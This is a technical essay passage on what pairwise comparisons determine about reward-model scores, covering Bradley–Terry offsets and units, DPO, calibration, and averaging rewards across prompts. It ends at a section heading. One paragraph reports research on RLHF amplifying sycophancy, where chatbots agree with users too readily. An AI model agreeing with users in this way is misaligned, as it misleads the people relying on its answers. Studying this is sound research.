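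Within one connected set, the rule that odds multiply requires their logarithms to add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. In the example, the log-odds of 1 for a over b, 2 for b over c and −3 for c over a add up to zero. Xing proves that when the odds follow this rule, the scores are unique up to a single constant.

Real choices don't always fit the Bradley–Terry formula. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, Xing found loops whose sums differ from zero by more than chance would explain. The trained scores then depend on which pairs raters compared and how often. In one of Xing's examples, raters prefer response A to B and A to C about 60% of the time, and B to C about 88% of the time. A wins both of its comparisons, but if each pair is equally common in the data, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put B above A. The five families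 describe only what remains open when the formula fits, so more is undetermined when it doesn't.

A prompt's responses can also form several connected sets. Suppose P has a fourth response, f, and raters compared only a with b and c with f. Adding a constant to both scores in one pair then leaves the difference within each pair unchanged, so the data do not determine whether a scores higher than c. One offset per prompt is enough only if the comparisons connect all of the prompt's responses.

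Connecting a large set of items through randomly chosen comparisons takes a lot of data. *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (2020) uses the standard random-graph result that n items will almost certainly fall into unconnected sets if the probability of comparing any given pair is clearly below (log n)/n. For 1,000 items, this threshold is about 0.7% of all pairs, or roughly 3,450 comparisons. Choosing the pairs carefully could connect the same items with 999 comparisons.

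Rankings of chatbots easily pass this threshold. Sun and colleagues describe a Chatbot Arena dataset with 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. Training data for reward models, by contrast, often has only N/2 comparisons for N responses, with each response appearing once. If no response in HelpSteer3-Preference appears in more than one sample, even unlimited votes on every pair would determine only the score difference within each of about 40,000 pairs. Each pair would still have its own undetermined additive constant.

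A single vote on a pair does not determine the gap between the two scores. The winner has won 100% of the recorded comparisons, so a larger gap always fits better. The Bradley–Terry loss is 0.049 at a gap of 3 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10, and no finite gap minimizes it. Li and Xu discuss this problem, which statisticians call separation. A common remedy is to penalize large scores, but then the size of the penalty largely determines the size of the gap.

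### What the network adds

A reward model can nevertheless score every response, including those no rater has seen, because it uses the same parameters for all of them. *Ranking with Features* (2018) shows how shared parameters can link separate sets of items. In its example, the only comparisons are between items 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 4 and 5. Ordinary Bradley–Terry scores cannot relate items 4 and 5 to the first three. But if each score is a weighted sum of the item's known features, all the comparisons help determine the same weights, which may be enough to place all five items on one scale.

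Suppose a score equals a weight w times the number of correct statements in a response. Responses a, b and c contain 3, 2 and 0 correct statements, and d contains 1. If raters prefer a to b 73% of the time, w must be 1. Response d therefore scores 1, although nobody has compared it with anything, and a scores higher than d. This assumes that a correct statement is worth as much in an answer to Q as in an answer to P, and that nothing else affects the score.

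A second feature could be the number of words in the prompt, with weight v. Two responses to the same prompt have the same value for this feature, so it cancels in every comparison and the loss does not depend on v. If v starts at 0.1, training leaves it at 0.1. If P is 50 words shorter than Q, this lowers P's scores by 5 points relative to Q's, which is exactly how the second model in the example differs from the first. A penalty on large weights would shrink v to zero, but that would reflect the developer's choice of penalty, not the raters' preferences.

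Reward models read the prompt as well as the response, so they can compute many features of this kind. Their parameters are also more entangled than two separate weights, so training on gaps can change the offsets as a side effect. The offsets in a finished model may look orderly for this reason. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) suggest, explicitly as speculation, that a network trained on many prompts with few responses each may adopt a single scale because this helps it generalize.

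Mathematical guarantees about neural networks don't remove the ambiguity either. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with enough data, a network's scores approach the true ones up to an additive constant. Their bound applies to gaps between responses paired as in the training data. If those pairs always share a prompt, the bound doesn't limit how far each prompt's scores may be shifted from any true common scale.

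### How direct preference optimization chooses an offset

For one important use, the offsets make no difference. In the last step of RLHF, developers adjust a language model to earn higher scores, but penalize it for moving too far from a reference model, usually the one they started with. A positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. The language model that strikes the best balance gives response y to prompt x the probability

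π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability of the response under the reference model, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all responses to x add up to 1. Adding c(x) to the scores multiplies both the exponential and Z(x) by e^(c(x)/β). The two factors cancel, so the best language model does not change.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) therefore calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, which is the second family of transformations. Equivalent reward functions predict the same choices, and the final step of training produces the same language model from each of them.

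They used this fact to train a language model on comparisons directly, without first training a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Calculating Z(x) is infeasible because it requires a sum over every possible response. But the last term depends only on the prompt, so it is an offset that cancels in every Bradley–Terry comparison. The method leaves it out and uses the first term as the score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, each equivalence class contains exactly one reward function of this form, the one for which Z(x) equals 1.

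So the method sets an offset for every prompt, although the raters' choices do not determine one. A response now scores zero if the trained language model gives it the same probability as the reference model did. Suppose β is 1 and the only possible responses to P are a, b and c, each of which the reference model produces a third of the time. Their scores of 3, 2 and 0 become 0.75, −0.25 and −2.25. The second model's scores of −2, −3 and −5, which are each 5 lower, become the same three numbers. If d and e are the only possible responses to Q and are equally likely under the reference model, d's score becomes 0.57, so a scores higher than d.

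Now suppose the reference model had produced response a 80% of the time, and b and c 10% of the time each. With the same preferences, a would score 0.17, less than d. The gaps between a, b and c would still be 1 and 2. The order of a and d would change only because the reference model was already likely to produce a, which is no reason to think a is a worse response.

### What other kinds of feedback fix

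Comparisons are only one way to learn a reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what several kinds of feedback would determine about a reward with unlimited data. They call the reward partially identifiable when many reward functions still fit. Their agent takes a series of steps, called an episode, and earns a reward at each one. The return is the sum of these rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

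We can treat a conversation with a chatbot as an episode that starts with the prompt, where the return corresponds to the score for the whole response. The table shows what each kind of feedback determines, ignoring steps that can never occur.

| Feedback | What it determines |
|---|---|
| The exact return of each episode | All returns |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | All returns, up to one constant |
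| Noisy comparisons of parts of episodes, including empty ones | The reward for every step |
| Choices between gambles over episodes | All returns, up to one constant and one unit |
| Comparisons without noise | The order of the returns, and sometimes more |

The noisy comparisons in this table follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a known noise level. They may also pair episodes that start differently, so only one constant remains undetermined, as in the first family. If raters compared only episodes with the same start, each start would have its own undetermined constant. Comparing parts of episodes can also determine the zero point, because an empty part has a return of zero.

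Noisy comparisons determine more about rewards than noiseless ones. If a has a higher reward than b, raters who never made mistakes would choose a every time, whether the gap was tiny or enormous. When raters do make mistakes, we can infer the size of the gap from how often they choose b. Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage depends heavily on the precise form of the noise, and real raters are unlikely to follow any simple formula exactly.

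Gambles can reveal the relative sizes of gaps without any such formula. Suppose a rater is indifferent between getting b for certain and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of a and a one-third chance of c. This places b two-thirds of the way from c to a, which agrees with scores of 0, 2 and 3. Instead of the assumption about noise, the method assumes that people weigh outcomes consistently by their probabilities. It leaves open the transformations αr + c, which lie inside the third family because the constant c is the same for every prompt.

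Expert demonstrations cannot identify prompt offsets. Skalse and colleagues show that the behaviour of an expert who usually, but not always, takes the best action cannot distinguish a reward function from versions of it altered by potential shaping. This transformation assigns a number to each state. It then changes each step's reward by subtracting the number of the state where the step begins and adding the discounted number of the state where it ends. Over a whole episode, everything added and subtracted cancels except the number for the starting state. When that state is a prompt, the scores of all its responses shift equally. An expert responding to prompt P chooses only among responses to P, so the expert's choices cannot show how those responses compare with responses to prompt Q.

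Combining two kinds of feedback narrows the possible reward functions if each rules out some that the other allows. But Skalse and colleagues found that most of the sources they studied leave similar ambiguities in any one environment. Adding ten thousand demonstrations and as many comparisons within prompts would still leave the prompt offsets undetermined, whereas suitable comparisons between prompts would fix them relative to one another.

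Whether the remaining freedom matters depends on how the scores are used. Skalse and colleagues compare the ambiguity that a kind of feedback leaves with the ambiguity that a given task can tolerate. The best of several responses to one prompt stays the same under all five families. Choosing between uncertain outcomes depends on more than the order of the scores. If a, b and c score 3, 2 and 0, getting b for certain is better than a coin flip between a and c, which averages 1.5. Squaring the scores keeps their order, but b then scores 4 and the coin flip averages 4.5, so the coin flip becomes the better choice.

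## Order, gaps, ratios and averages for one prompt

A prompt offset moves all of a prompt's scores by the same amount, so for claims about a single prompt, the five families of transformations reduce to three cases: a difference scale (families 1 and 2), an interval scale (families 3 and 4) and an ordinal scale (family 5).

The table below tests claims about responses a, b and c, which score 3, 2 and 0. Some claims are about policies, meaning language models considered as ways of producing responses. Policy X gives a or c on a coin flip, and policy Y always gives b.

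| Claim | Meaningful in families | Transformation that makes it false |
|---|---|---|
| a scores higher than b | 1 to 5 | None |
| b is at the 67th percentile of a, b and c | 1 to 5 | None |
| a is the best of the three | 1 to 5 | None |
| The gap between b and c is twice the gap between a and b | 1 to 4 | Square the scores (4 against 5) |
| An equal mix of b and c has a higher variance than an equal mix of a and b | 1 to 4 | Square the scores (4 against 6.25) |
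| Y has a higher mean score than X | 1 to 4 | Square the scores (4 against 4.5) |
| The gap between a and b is 1 | 1 and 2 | Double the scores (2) |
| The variance of the three scores is 1.56 | 1 and 2 | Double the scores (6.22) |
| e raised to the gap between a and b is 2.7 | 1 and 2 | Double the scores (7.4) |
| X has a higher mean of e^r than Y | 1 and 2 | Multiply the scores by 0.4 (2.16 against 2.23) |
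| a is 1.5 times as good as b | None | Subtract 1 from the scores (2 times) |

### Order, percentiles and the best of n

The claim that a scores higher than b means that raters choose a over b more than half the time. But different groups of raters can prefer different responses. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares the votes of experts and crowd workers in a dataset called MultiPref. In one comparison out of eleven, most experts preferred one response and most crowd workers preferred the other. The two groups ranked six language models in the same order because these disagreements cancelled out, but they still matter to someone who uses a score to pick a single response.

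A percentile is the share of responses in some pool that score no higher than the given one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so every family of transformations leaves it unchanged. *InfAlign* (2024) shows how little raw scores resemble percentiles. It scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts and plotted the scores against their ranks. The relation between scores and ranks differed from prompt to prompt, as one would expect when nothing in the training data fixes a common zero. The paper therefore calls the reward model "miscalibrated", but this means only that its scores differ from percentiles. The model could still predict raters' choices accurately.

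Percentiles discard the size of the gaps, and they depend on the pool. If a language model produces a, b and c equally often, b is at the 67th percentile. If it produces c 80% of the time and a and b 10% of the time each, b is at the 90th percentile, although b is no better.

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. The same response wins under every family, but claims about how much selection helps hold under fewer of them. With a, b and c equally likely, one response has a mean score of 1.67 and the better of two has a mean of 2.33. The gain of 0.67 stays the same under any offset. Calling it a 40% improvement is not meaningful, because the second model in the example, which scores every response to this prompt 5 points lower, gives means of −3.33 and −2.67.

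A win rate describes the benefit without using scores. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the better of two responses would beat a single fresh response 61% of the time, counting a response against itself as half a win. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) points out that measuring such a win rate doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model. One only needs to know how often raters prefer each response to each of the others.

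### Gaps and their ratios

A gap of 1 means a 73% preference only if the noise level is known, and the same goes for any rule that discards pairs with a gap below some cut-off. Ratios of gaps need less, because both the constant and the unit cancel:

[(αr(b) + c) − (αr(c) + c)] / [(αr(a) + c) − (αr(b) + c)] = [r(b) − r(c)] / [r(a) − r(b)] = 2

Raters prefer a to b by odds of 2.7 to 1 and b to c by odds of 7.4 to 1, and 7.4 is the square of 2.7. Doubling the gap therefore squares the odds, but it does not mean that the improvement matters twice as much.

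*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two excellent responses, one that raters prefer to a reference response 99% of the time and another that they prefer 99.9% of the time. Their reward scores differ by 2.3, the same as the gap between a response that equals the reference and one that beats it 91% of the time. If the reference is already good, a reader would hardly notice the difference between the two excellent responses. Yet when the penalty strength β is 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the odds of producing the better one rather than the other by 10.

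The same problem arises with serious errors. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected response in both cases, so the formula gives both corrections about the same gap. Whitfill and Slocum therefore collected over 25,000 judgments of how much raters would pay to replace one response with another. Training on these amounts instead of choices reduced the mean squared error on held-out amounts by 56%.

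This is good evidence that payments contain information that choices lack, but the figure is hard to interpret. Squared error depends on the unit, and a gap in log-odds has no fixed conversion to money, so gaps in exactly the right proportions could still have a large error unless someone rescaled them first. Whitfill and Slocum also object to the Bradley–Terry model because the payments are more sharply peaked, with thinner tails, than a logistic distribution. But the model makes an assumption about noise in repeated choices between the same two responses, whereas their distribution pools many pairs whose responses differ in quality by different amounts.

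Correlation avoids the problem of units. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses it on synthetic data, where the true differences in quality are known. The gaps from ordinary Bradley–Terry models consistently correlated with the true differences, so these models learn something about how strong preferences are. A method that also used signals of strength, such as how long raters took to choose, did better. *ResponseRank* warns that what ordinary models learn about strength may be weak and may depend on whether their assumptions hold.

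Sometimes the unit doesn't affect the final language model. Doubling both β and every score leaves the best policy unchanged, so a developer who tries many values of β will find the same policies in either unit. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses a result of this kind for rewards that are weighted sums of features, where only the direction of the weight vector, not its length, affects which policies are available.

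### What "twice as good" can mean

The ratio of 3 to 2 is 1.5, but adding a constant k to both scores changes it to (3 + k)/(2 + k), which can be any number except 1, depending on k. In the second model the scores are −2 and −3, and a reader might take their ratio of 0.67 to mean that a is the worse response.

It is easy to make this mistake in a formula. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) turns the scores of four responses into the probability that each is the best. Its appendix gives this probability as each score divided by the sum of the scores. Applied to a, b and c, the printed formula gives 60%, 40% and 0% in the first model, but 20%, 30% and 50% in the second, where the worst response is rated most likely to be the best. Raising e to the power of each score before dividing gives 70.5%, 26% and 3.5% in both models. The paper exponentiates logarithmic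 scores elsewhere, so the appendix may have omitted a step.

The exponential also gives "twice as good" a proper meaning, because e raised to the gap between two scores equals the predicted odds that the first response is preferred. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these odds. A developer could call one response twice as good as another if raters prefer it by 2 to 1, which corresponds to a gap of 0.69 and a probability of 67%, but reporting the odds would be clearer.

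Doubling the odds does not double the probability. Doubling even odds raises the probability from 50% to 67%, but doubling odds of 9 to 1 raises it only from 90% to 95%. When raters choose the best of several responses, the exponential of the gap between two responses' scores can also be the ratio of their probabilities of being chosen. In the three-way choice above, a is 2.7 times as likely as b to be the favourite (70.5% against 26%). This calculation uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to larger sets, and raters' choices may not follow that model.

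The figure of 1.5 also has a legitimate use, as a ratio of gaps measured from c. Response a is 3 points above c and b is 2 points above it, so a's advantage over c is 1.5 times b's. This ratio is meaningful in the first four families, but it depends on the response chosen for comparison. If that response scored −1, a's advantage over it would be only 1.33 times b's.

### Averages over responses

Policy X has an average score of 1.5 and policy Y has an average score of 2, so Y seems better. One can also write the Bradley–Terry model with strengths, s = e^r, although Lambert notes that rewriting it with scores is common. The strengths of a, b and c are 20.1, 7.4 and 1. X then has an average strength of 10.5 and Y has an average strength of 7.4, so X seems better.

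More comparisons cannot show whether to average scores or strengths, because both forms give the same probability for every pair. The invariance test cannot show this either. In the second model, Y has the higher mean score (−3, against −3.5 for X), but X has the higher mean strength (0.071, against 0.050 for Y). The offset changes neither ranking, so each is meaningful on its own scale. The conflict arises when someone uses one of these rankings to show that a policy gives better responses on average.

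The scale determines whether a's advantage over b is larger than c's disadvantage. Replacing b with a raises the score by 1 point, and replacing b with c lowers it by 2. The same changes raise the strength by 12.7 and lower it by 6.4. X makes each change half the time, so its average is lower than b's value on the score scale but higher on the strength scale.

Averaging choice probabilities instead doesn't remove the need to choose. The next table compares the two policies in five ways, none of which depends on the offset.

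| Quantity averaged | Policy X | Policy Y | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.5 | 2 | Y |
| Strength | 10.5 | 7.4 | X |
| Probability of beating b | 42.5% | 50% | Y |
| Probability of beating a | 27.4% | 26.9% | X |
| Logarithm of the probability of beating b | −1.22 | −0.69 | Y |

The two rows on winning measure performance against different opponents. X wins less often against b because c is a very weak response. When the opponent is a, b is also at a disadvantage, and X gains from sometimes giving a itself.

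*Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues for judging preference learning by win rates. It proves that a form of win rate is the only kind of evaluation that respects both preferences between responses and how common the responses are. A win rate has the advantage of describing something observable, but it measures how often a policy wins, regardless of how badly it loses.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies the tendency of chatbots to agree with users too readily. It proves that even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, raters may almost always prefer agreeing responses that have a lower mean reward than disagreeing ones. For example, suppose responses that disagree with the user score 0, while nine out of ten agreeing responses score 3 and the tenth scores −40. The agreeing responses win 86% of comparisons, but their mean score is −1.3.

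A defender of mean scores might correctly reply that a separate reason can justify one scale over another. For instance, a theory of choice under risk would use people's choices between gambles to find the scale on which averages match their preferences. Wang and colleagues give a different reason. They call a response "good" if raters would prefer it to a reference response, and they want training to favour responses according to their chance of being good. Training multiplies a response's probability by e^(reward/β), so the reward that does this is the logarithm of that chance.

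With b as the reference, this reward gives the last row of the table, where Y is ahead. In their experiments with small language models, it led to better results than the raw scores, although other models, not people, judged the responses. The argument is sound if one accepts its goal, but the goal doesn't come from the comparisons. Wang and colleagues write that "Bradley-Terry rewards don't automatically correspond to utilities". The model predicts how often raters would choose a over b and b over c, but not what risk of getting c they would accept for a chance of getting a.

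An unknown noise level counts somewhat in favour of mean scores. Multiplying the scores by 0.4 leaves Y ahead on mean score but changes the ranking by mean strength, putting Y ahead there too. The ranking by strength is therefore not meaningful in families 3 and 4. The mean score is more robust, but that doesn't establish that a point gained is worth a point lost.

Some comparisons of averages don't depend on the choice of scale. If a third policy gives a or b with equal chance, it never does worse than Y and does better half the time, so its average is higher for scores, strengths and every other strictly increasing function of the scores. More generally, one policy has the higher average on every such scale if it is at least as likely as the other to reach each possible level, and more likely to reach some of them. X and Y fail this check because X is more likely to reach 3 but less likely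 to reach 2. The check is worth making before choosing a scale, at least for a single prompt, but averages over prompts raise further difficulties.

### Do predicted probabilities match raters' choices?

The logistic function turns a gap into a probability, but only observed choices can show whether that probability is right. If a reward model is calibrated, raters choose the favoured response in 73% of the pairs for which it predicts a probability of 73%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging reward models by their calibration, their accuracy on new pairs and their effects in use, rather than reading raw scores as absolute utilities.

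The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins and averages the difference between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by the number of pairs in the bin. Suppose a model predicts 73% for 100 pairs and 88% for another 100, while raters choose the favoured response in 65 and 84 of them, respectively. The differences are 8 and 4 percentage points, so the error is 6 points.

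An early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023), found that unfamiliar prompts and responses reduced accuracy and changed calibration. Recent results are fairly encouraging. *RewardUQ* (2026) trained several kinds of reward model on three datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. The calibration error was typically below 10 points. Smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 50% and were slightly overconfident when they made firmer predictions.

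The team helped these models by first choosing training settings that kept the error below 5 points on validation data. A ten-point error can also be large when one reads gaps as odds. If a model predicts 88%, or odds of 7.4 to 1, and the true figure is 78%, the true odds are only 3.5 to 1.

Thies and colleagues examined the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the relation was imperfect and was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. This test concerns the probability of picking the correct response out of four, not how often people prefer one response to another. Thies and colleagues also prove that a model can be calibrated for every pair and still be wrong about complete rankings.

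*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports calibration errors on RewardBench of 26.7% for a baseline model and 10.6% and 5.2% for two versions of its method. These errors concern the probability that a single response is bad, normal or good, so they cannot show whether a reward gap of 1 means a 73% preference.

A model can have a low calibration error and still be useless for choosing a response. RewardUQ counts every pair in both orders, because otherwise the chosen response would always come first. Under this procedure, a model that gave every response the same score would predict 50% for every pair and have an error of exactly zero.

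Averages can also hide errors. Suppose a reward model gives many pairs of responses a score gap of 1, and half of the pairs are about arithmetic and half about poetry. If raters choose the favoured response 90% of the time for arithmetic and 56% for poetry, the overall frequency is 73%, which is what a gap of 1 predicts, so the model looks calibrated. But it is underconfident about arithmetic and overconfident about poetry. The fourth family of transformations allows for this by giving each prompt its own noise level.

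The best test of a predicted 73% would be to ask many people about the same pair, but most benchmarks record just one winner. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four datasets with several judgments per pair, including MultiPref and HelpSteer3. It trains some reward models on the share of raters who chose each response and others on the majority's choice alone, which discards information about the gap. If seven out of ten raters prefer a response, the best-fitting gap is 0.85, but when only the win is recorded, a larger gap always fits better. Even the full shares are rough with few raters, since with three raters the share preferring a response can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

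In a broader comparison, *CHARM* (2025) used a Skywork reward model to score responses from 24 language models, then compared the resulting win rates with those expected from the models' Chatbot Arena ratings, which are based on human votes. The reward model favoured some language models more than people did, and an adjustment reduced this bias. Arena users write their own prompts, so differences between the two sets of prompts could explain part of the mismatch.

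Some miscalibration would remain even with unlimited data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the actual choice probabilities, by a standard measure of distance between distributions. If raters' choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula, even the closest model must give the wrong probabilities for some pairs.

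If predictions are merely too confident or too cautious overall, a developer can correct them afterwards. *WildReward* (2026) does this with Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, m and k, to observed results and predicts a probability of σ(m × gap + k). The slope m supplies the missing unit. If m is 0.5 and k is zero, a gap of 2 means a 73% chance of winning instead of 88%. For a pair in arbitrary order, k should be zero, because otherwise the probabilities of a beating b and b beating a don't add up to 1. With k at 0.5, two responses with equal scores would each have a 62% chance of beating the other. A single slope also assumes the same noise level for every prompt, so it could not correct the errors about arithmetic and poetry.

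## Averages and correlations across prompts

Developers usually judge a language model on hundreds or thousands of prompts and report its average reward. This average depends on the arbitrary offset in each prompt's rewards. The difference between two models' averages can still be meaningful, but only if both models answer the same prompts and a point of reward has the same size on every prompt.

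### Two policies on the same prompts

Suppose two policies answer the same N prompts. Let r(x, π) be the score of policy π's response to prompt x, or its mean score if the policy varies its responses. If every prompt counts equally, the policy's mean reward is

M(π) = (1/N) Σ r(x, π)

Adding an offset c(x) to all scores for each prompt changes this to

M′(π) = (1/N) Σ [r(x, π) + c(x)] = M(π) + (1/N) Σ c(x)

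The added term depends only on the prompts, so it is the same for both policies and cancels when we subtract one mean from the other:

M′(2) − M′(1) = M(2) − M(1)

In the two-prompt example, let policy 1 respond with a and e, and policy 2 with b and d. Each policy gives the better response to one prompt.

| Scores | Mean for policy 1 (a, e) | Mean for policy 2 (b, d) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3 − 1)/2 = 1 | (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 | Policy 2 by 0.5 |
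| P lowered by 5 | (−2 − 1)/2 = −1.5 | (−3 + 1)/2 = −1 | Policy 2 by 0.5 |
| P tripled | (9 − 1)/2 = 4 | (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5 | Policy 1 by 0.5 |

Lowering P's scores by 5 reduces both means by 2.5 points and leaves policy 2's lead unchanged. Tripling P's scores, which is admissible when each prompt has its own unknown noise level (family 4), reverses the result. Policy 1 is ahead by 1 point on P and policy 2 by 2 points on Q, so multiplying P's scores by more than two puts policy 1 ahead. Differences in noise level of this size are plausible. Khorasani and colleagues allowed for noise levels that differ by a factor of four.

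The claim that policy 2 has the higher mean is therefore meaningful in families 1 to 3, but the claim that it leads by 0.5 is meaningful only in families 1 and 2. The claim that its mean is 50% higher is not meaningful in any family. If one policy scored higher on every prompt, it would have the higher mean whatever the units.

Shifting all the scores on a prompt by the same amount can change which policy has the higher median across prompts. Stevens allowed the median, unlike the mean, for ordinal scales, and Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, also recommends medians for ordinal data, but this advice assumes that all the values are on the same scale. Suppose one policy scores 1, 4 and 5 on three prompts and another scores 3 on each, so the medians are 4 and 3. If we lower the middle prompt's scores by 10 and raise the last prompt's by 10, the policies score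 1, −6 and 15 against 3, −7 and 13, and the medians become 1 and 3. The median of the gaps between the policies is 1 in both cases, so a developer who wants a median should first subtract one policy's score from the other's on each prompt.

### When the prompts differ

The cancellation also works for weighted averages, such as one that counts each prompt by how often users ask it, as long as both policies get the same weights. If policy 1's average gives prompt x the weight w₁(x) and policy 2's gives it w₂(x), the offsets change policy 2's lead by

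Σ [w₂(x) − w₁(x)] c(x)

This is zero for every possible set of offsets only if the weights are identical.

Even a small difference in the policies' shares of responses on each prompt can change which policy has the higher mean. For instance, if an evaluation drops responses that time out, policy 1 might have 60% of its remaining responses on P while policy 2 has 50%. Policy 1's mean is then 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.4, slightly below policy 2's 1.5. Adding 5 to every score on P changes the means to 4.4 and 4, so policy 1 now has the higher mean.

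If each policy answers its own random sample from the same pool of prompts, the offsets cancel on average but add noise. If the offsets have a standard deviation of 5 points and each policy answers 500 prompts, the offsets alone give the difference between the means a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, which could easily hide a real difference. Using the same 500 prompts for both policies removes this noise.

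Comparing a single policy's results on different subjects fails in the same way. Suppose P asks for code and Q for a poem. In the first model, policy 1 scores 3 on the code and −1 on the poem, so it seems better at coding. In the second model, it scores −2 and −1, so it seems better at poetry. Thousands of prompts of each kind would not help, because comparisons within prompts cannot show whether coding prompts have higher offsets on average. "The model does better on coding than on poetry" is therefore meaningless. A developer can say that policy 1 is ahead of policy 2 on the code and behind it on the poem, because that is true in both models. Similarly, a rise in mean reward during training shows progress only if the mix of prompts stays the same.

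### Mean reward, win rate and number of wins

One can also combine results from several prompts by averaging predicted win rates or by counting which policy scores higher on each prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, policy 1's response beats policy 2's 73.1% of the time on P, where the gap is 1, and 11.9% of the time on Q, where the gap is −2, so policy 1's average predicted win rate is 42.5%. If one counts instead, each policy wins on one prompt.

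| Measure | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | Policy 2 leads by 0.5 | A point of reward counts the same on every prompt, however large the gap already is |
| Predicted win rate | Policy 1 wins 42.5% | The formula's probabilities are right, and a percentage point counts the same on every prompt |
| Number of wins | One each | Every win counts the same, however narrow |

None of these results depends on the offsets. The number of wins also stays the same under any change of unit, but it gives equal weight to prompts on which raters would be nearly evenly split and prompts on which they would be almost unanimous.

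Mean reward and predicted win rate can favor different policies. Suppose a policy is ahead by 2 points on each of two prompts and behind by 5 on a third. Its mean reward is lower by a third of a point, but its predicted win rate is 59%, because being behind by 5 instead of 3 lowers its chance of winning on that prompt by only about four percentage points. If we divide all the gaps by ten, the predicted win rate falls to 49%, so both measures favor the other policy. If we multiply them by ten, it rises to 67%, or two wins out of three. The win rate behaves like mean reward when choices are very noisy and like a count of wins when they are almost noiseless. Predicting it from scores therefore requires a known unit, but measuring it by asking raters to compare the policies' responses directly does not.

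The theorem in *Preference learning made easy* that supports win rates also allows measures that replace the choice probability with any strictly increasing function of it. If that function is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry formula holds, the measure is the difference in mean reward. The theorem does not cover a count of wins, because a count treats probabilities of 73% and 95% alike. The paper also proves that, under the formula, the same policy is best by every measure the theorem allows. In the example, that policy gives a and d, the top response to each prompt. Developers rarely have such a policy, however, and when they compare two imperfect ones, the choice of measure can determine which ranks higher.

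### Prompts in the place of persons

Economists study a problem with the same structure in social choice theory, which is about how to rank options for a group whose members' interests conflict. Prompts correspond to people, policies to options, and a policy's score on a prompt to a person's welfare under an option. A prompt offset then corresponds to not knowing where one person's zero of welfare lies relative to another's.

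In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) proved that adding up welfare needs comparable units but not comparable zeros. They also proved that, given these comparisons and no others, it is the only rule that satisfies some mild conditions. Applied to prompts, the rule must give a complete and consistent ranking of at least three policies for any possible scores, and must meet four further requirements:

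- The order of two policies depends only on their own scores.
- A policy that scores at least as high as another on every prompt, and higher on one, ranks above it.
- All prompts count alike.
- Moving each prompt's zero separately, or changing the unit for all prompts together, leaves the ranking unchanged.

Two policies that score (3, −1) and (2, 0), with equal totals, illustrate the proof. Because prompts count alike, we may sort each list, which gives (−1, 3) and (0, 2). Because each prompt's zero is arbitrary, we may subtract −1 from both first scores and 2 from both second scores, which leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0). Sorting again makes the lists identical, so the policies must tie. The same method shows that any two policies with equal totals tie, and the second requirement then ranks any policy with a higher total above one with a lower total.

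Predicted win rates also ignore offsets and treat prompts alike, yet they can disagree with totals. They escape the theorem because they don't always give a consistent ranking. Consider three policies, K, L and M, on three prompts:

| Prompt | K | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Policy K beats L, L beats M, and M beats K, each 59% of the time, although all three have a mean score of 2. Comparing every policy with one fixed opponent removes the cycle, but the order of two policies then depends on the opponent's scores as well as their own.

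This is a good argument for mean reward, but as d'Aspremont and Gevers point out, a sum does not reflect how welfare is distributed. The fourth requirement makes this unavoidable. A developer worried about serious failures might prefer to rank policies by their worst score on any prompt. In the first model, the worst scores are −1 for policy 1 and 1 for policy 2, so policy 2 ranks higher. In the second model, they are −2 and −3, so policy 1 ranks higher. Finding a policy's worst prompt requires comparing levels across prompts, and the offsets make such comparisons meaningless.

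Some of the requirements are easy to relax. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) explains that dropping equal treatment allows weighted sums, such as an average that gives common prompts more weight. But the paper also shows that knowing which gaps are larger isn't enough to compare totals. If policy 1 gains more on one prompt than policy 2 gains on either of two others, policy 2's two gains together may or may not outweigh policy 1's, and labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" aren't enough to determine whether they do.

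### Separate units and Sen's theorem

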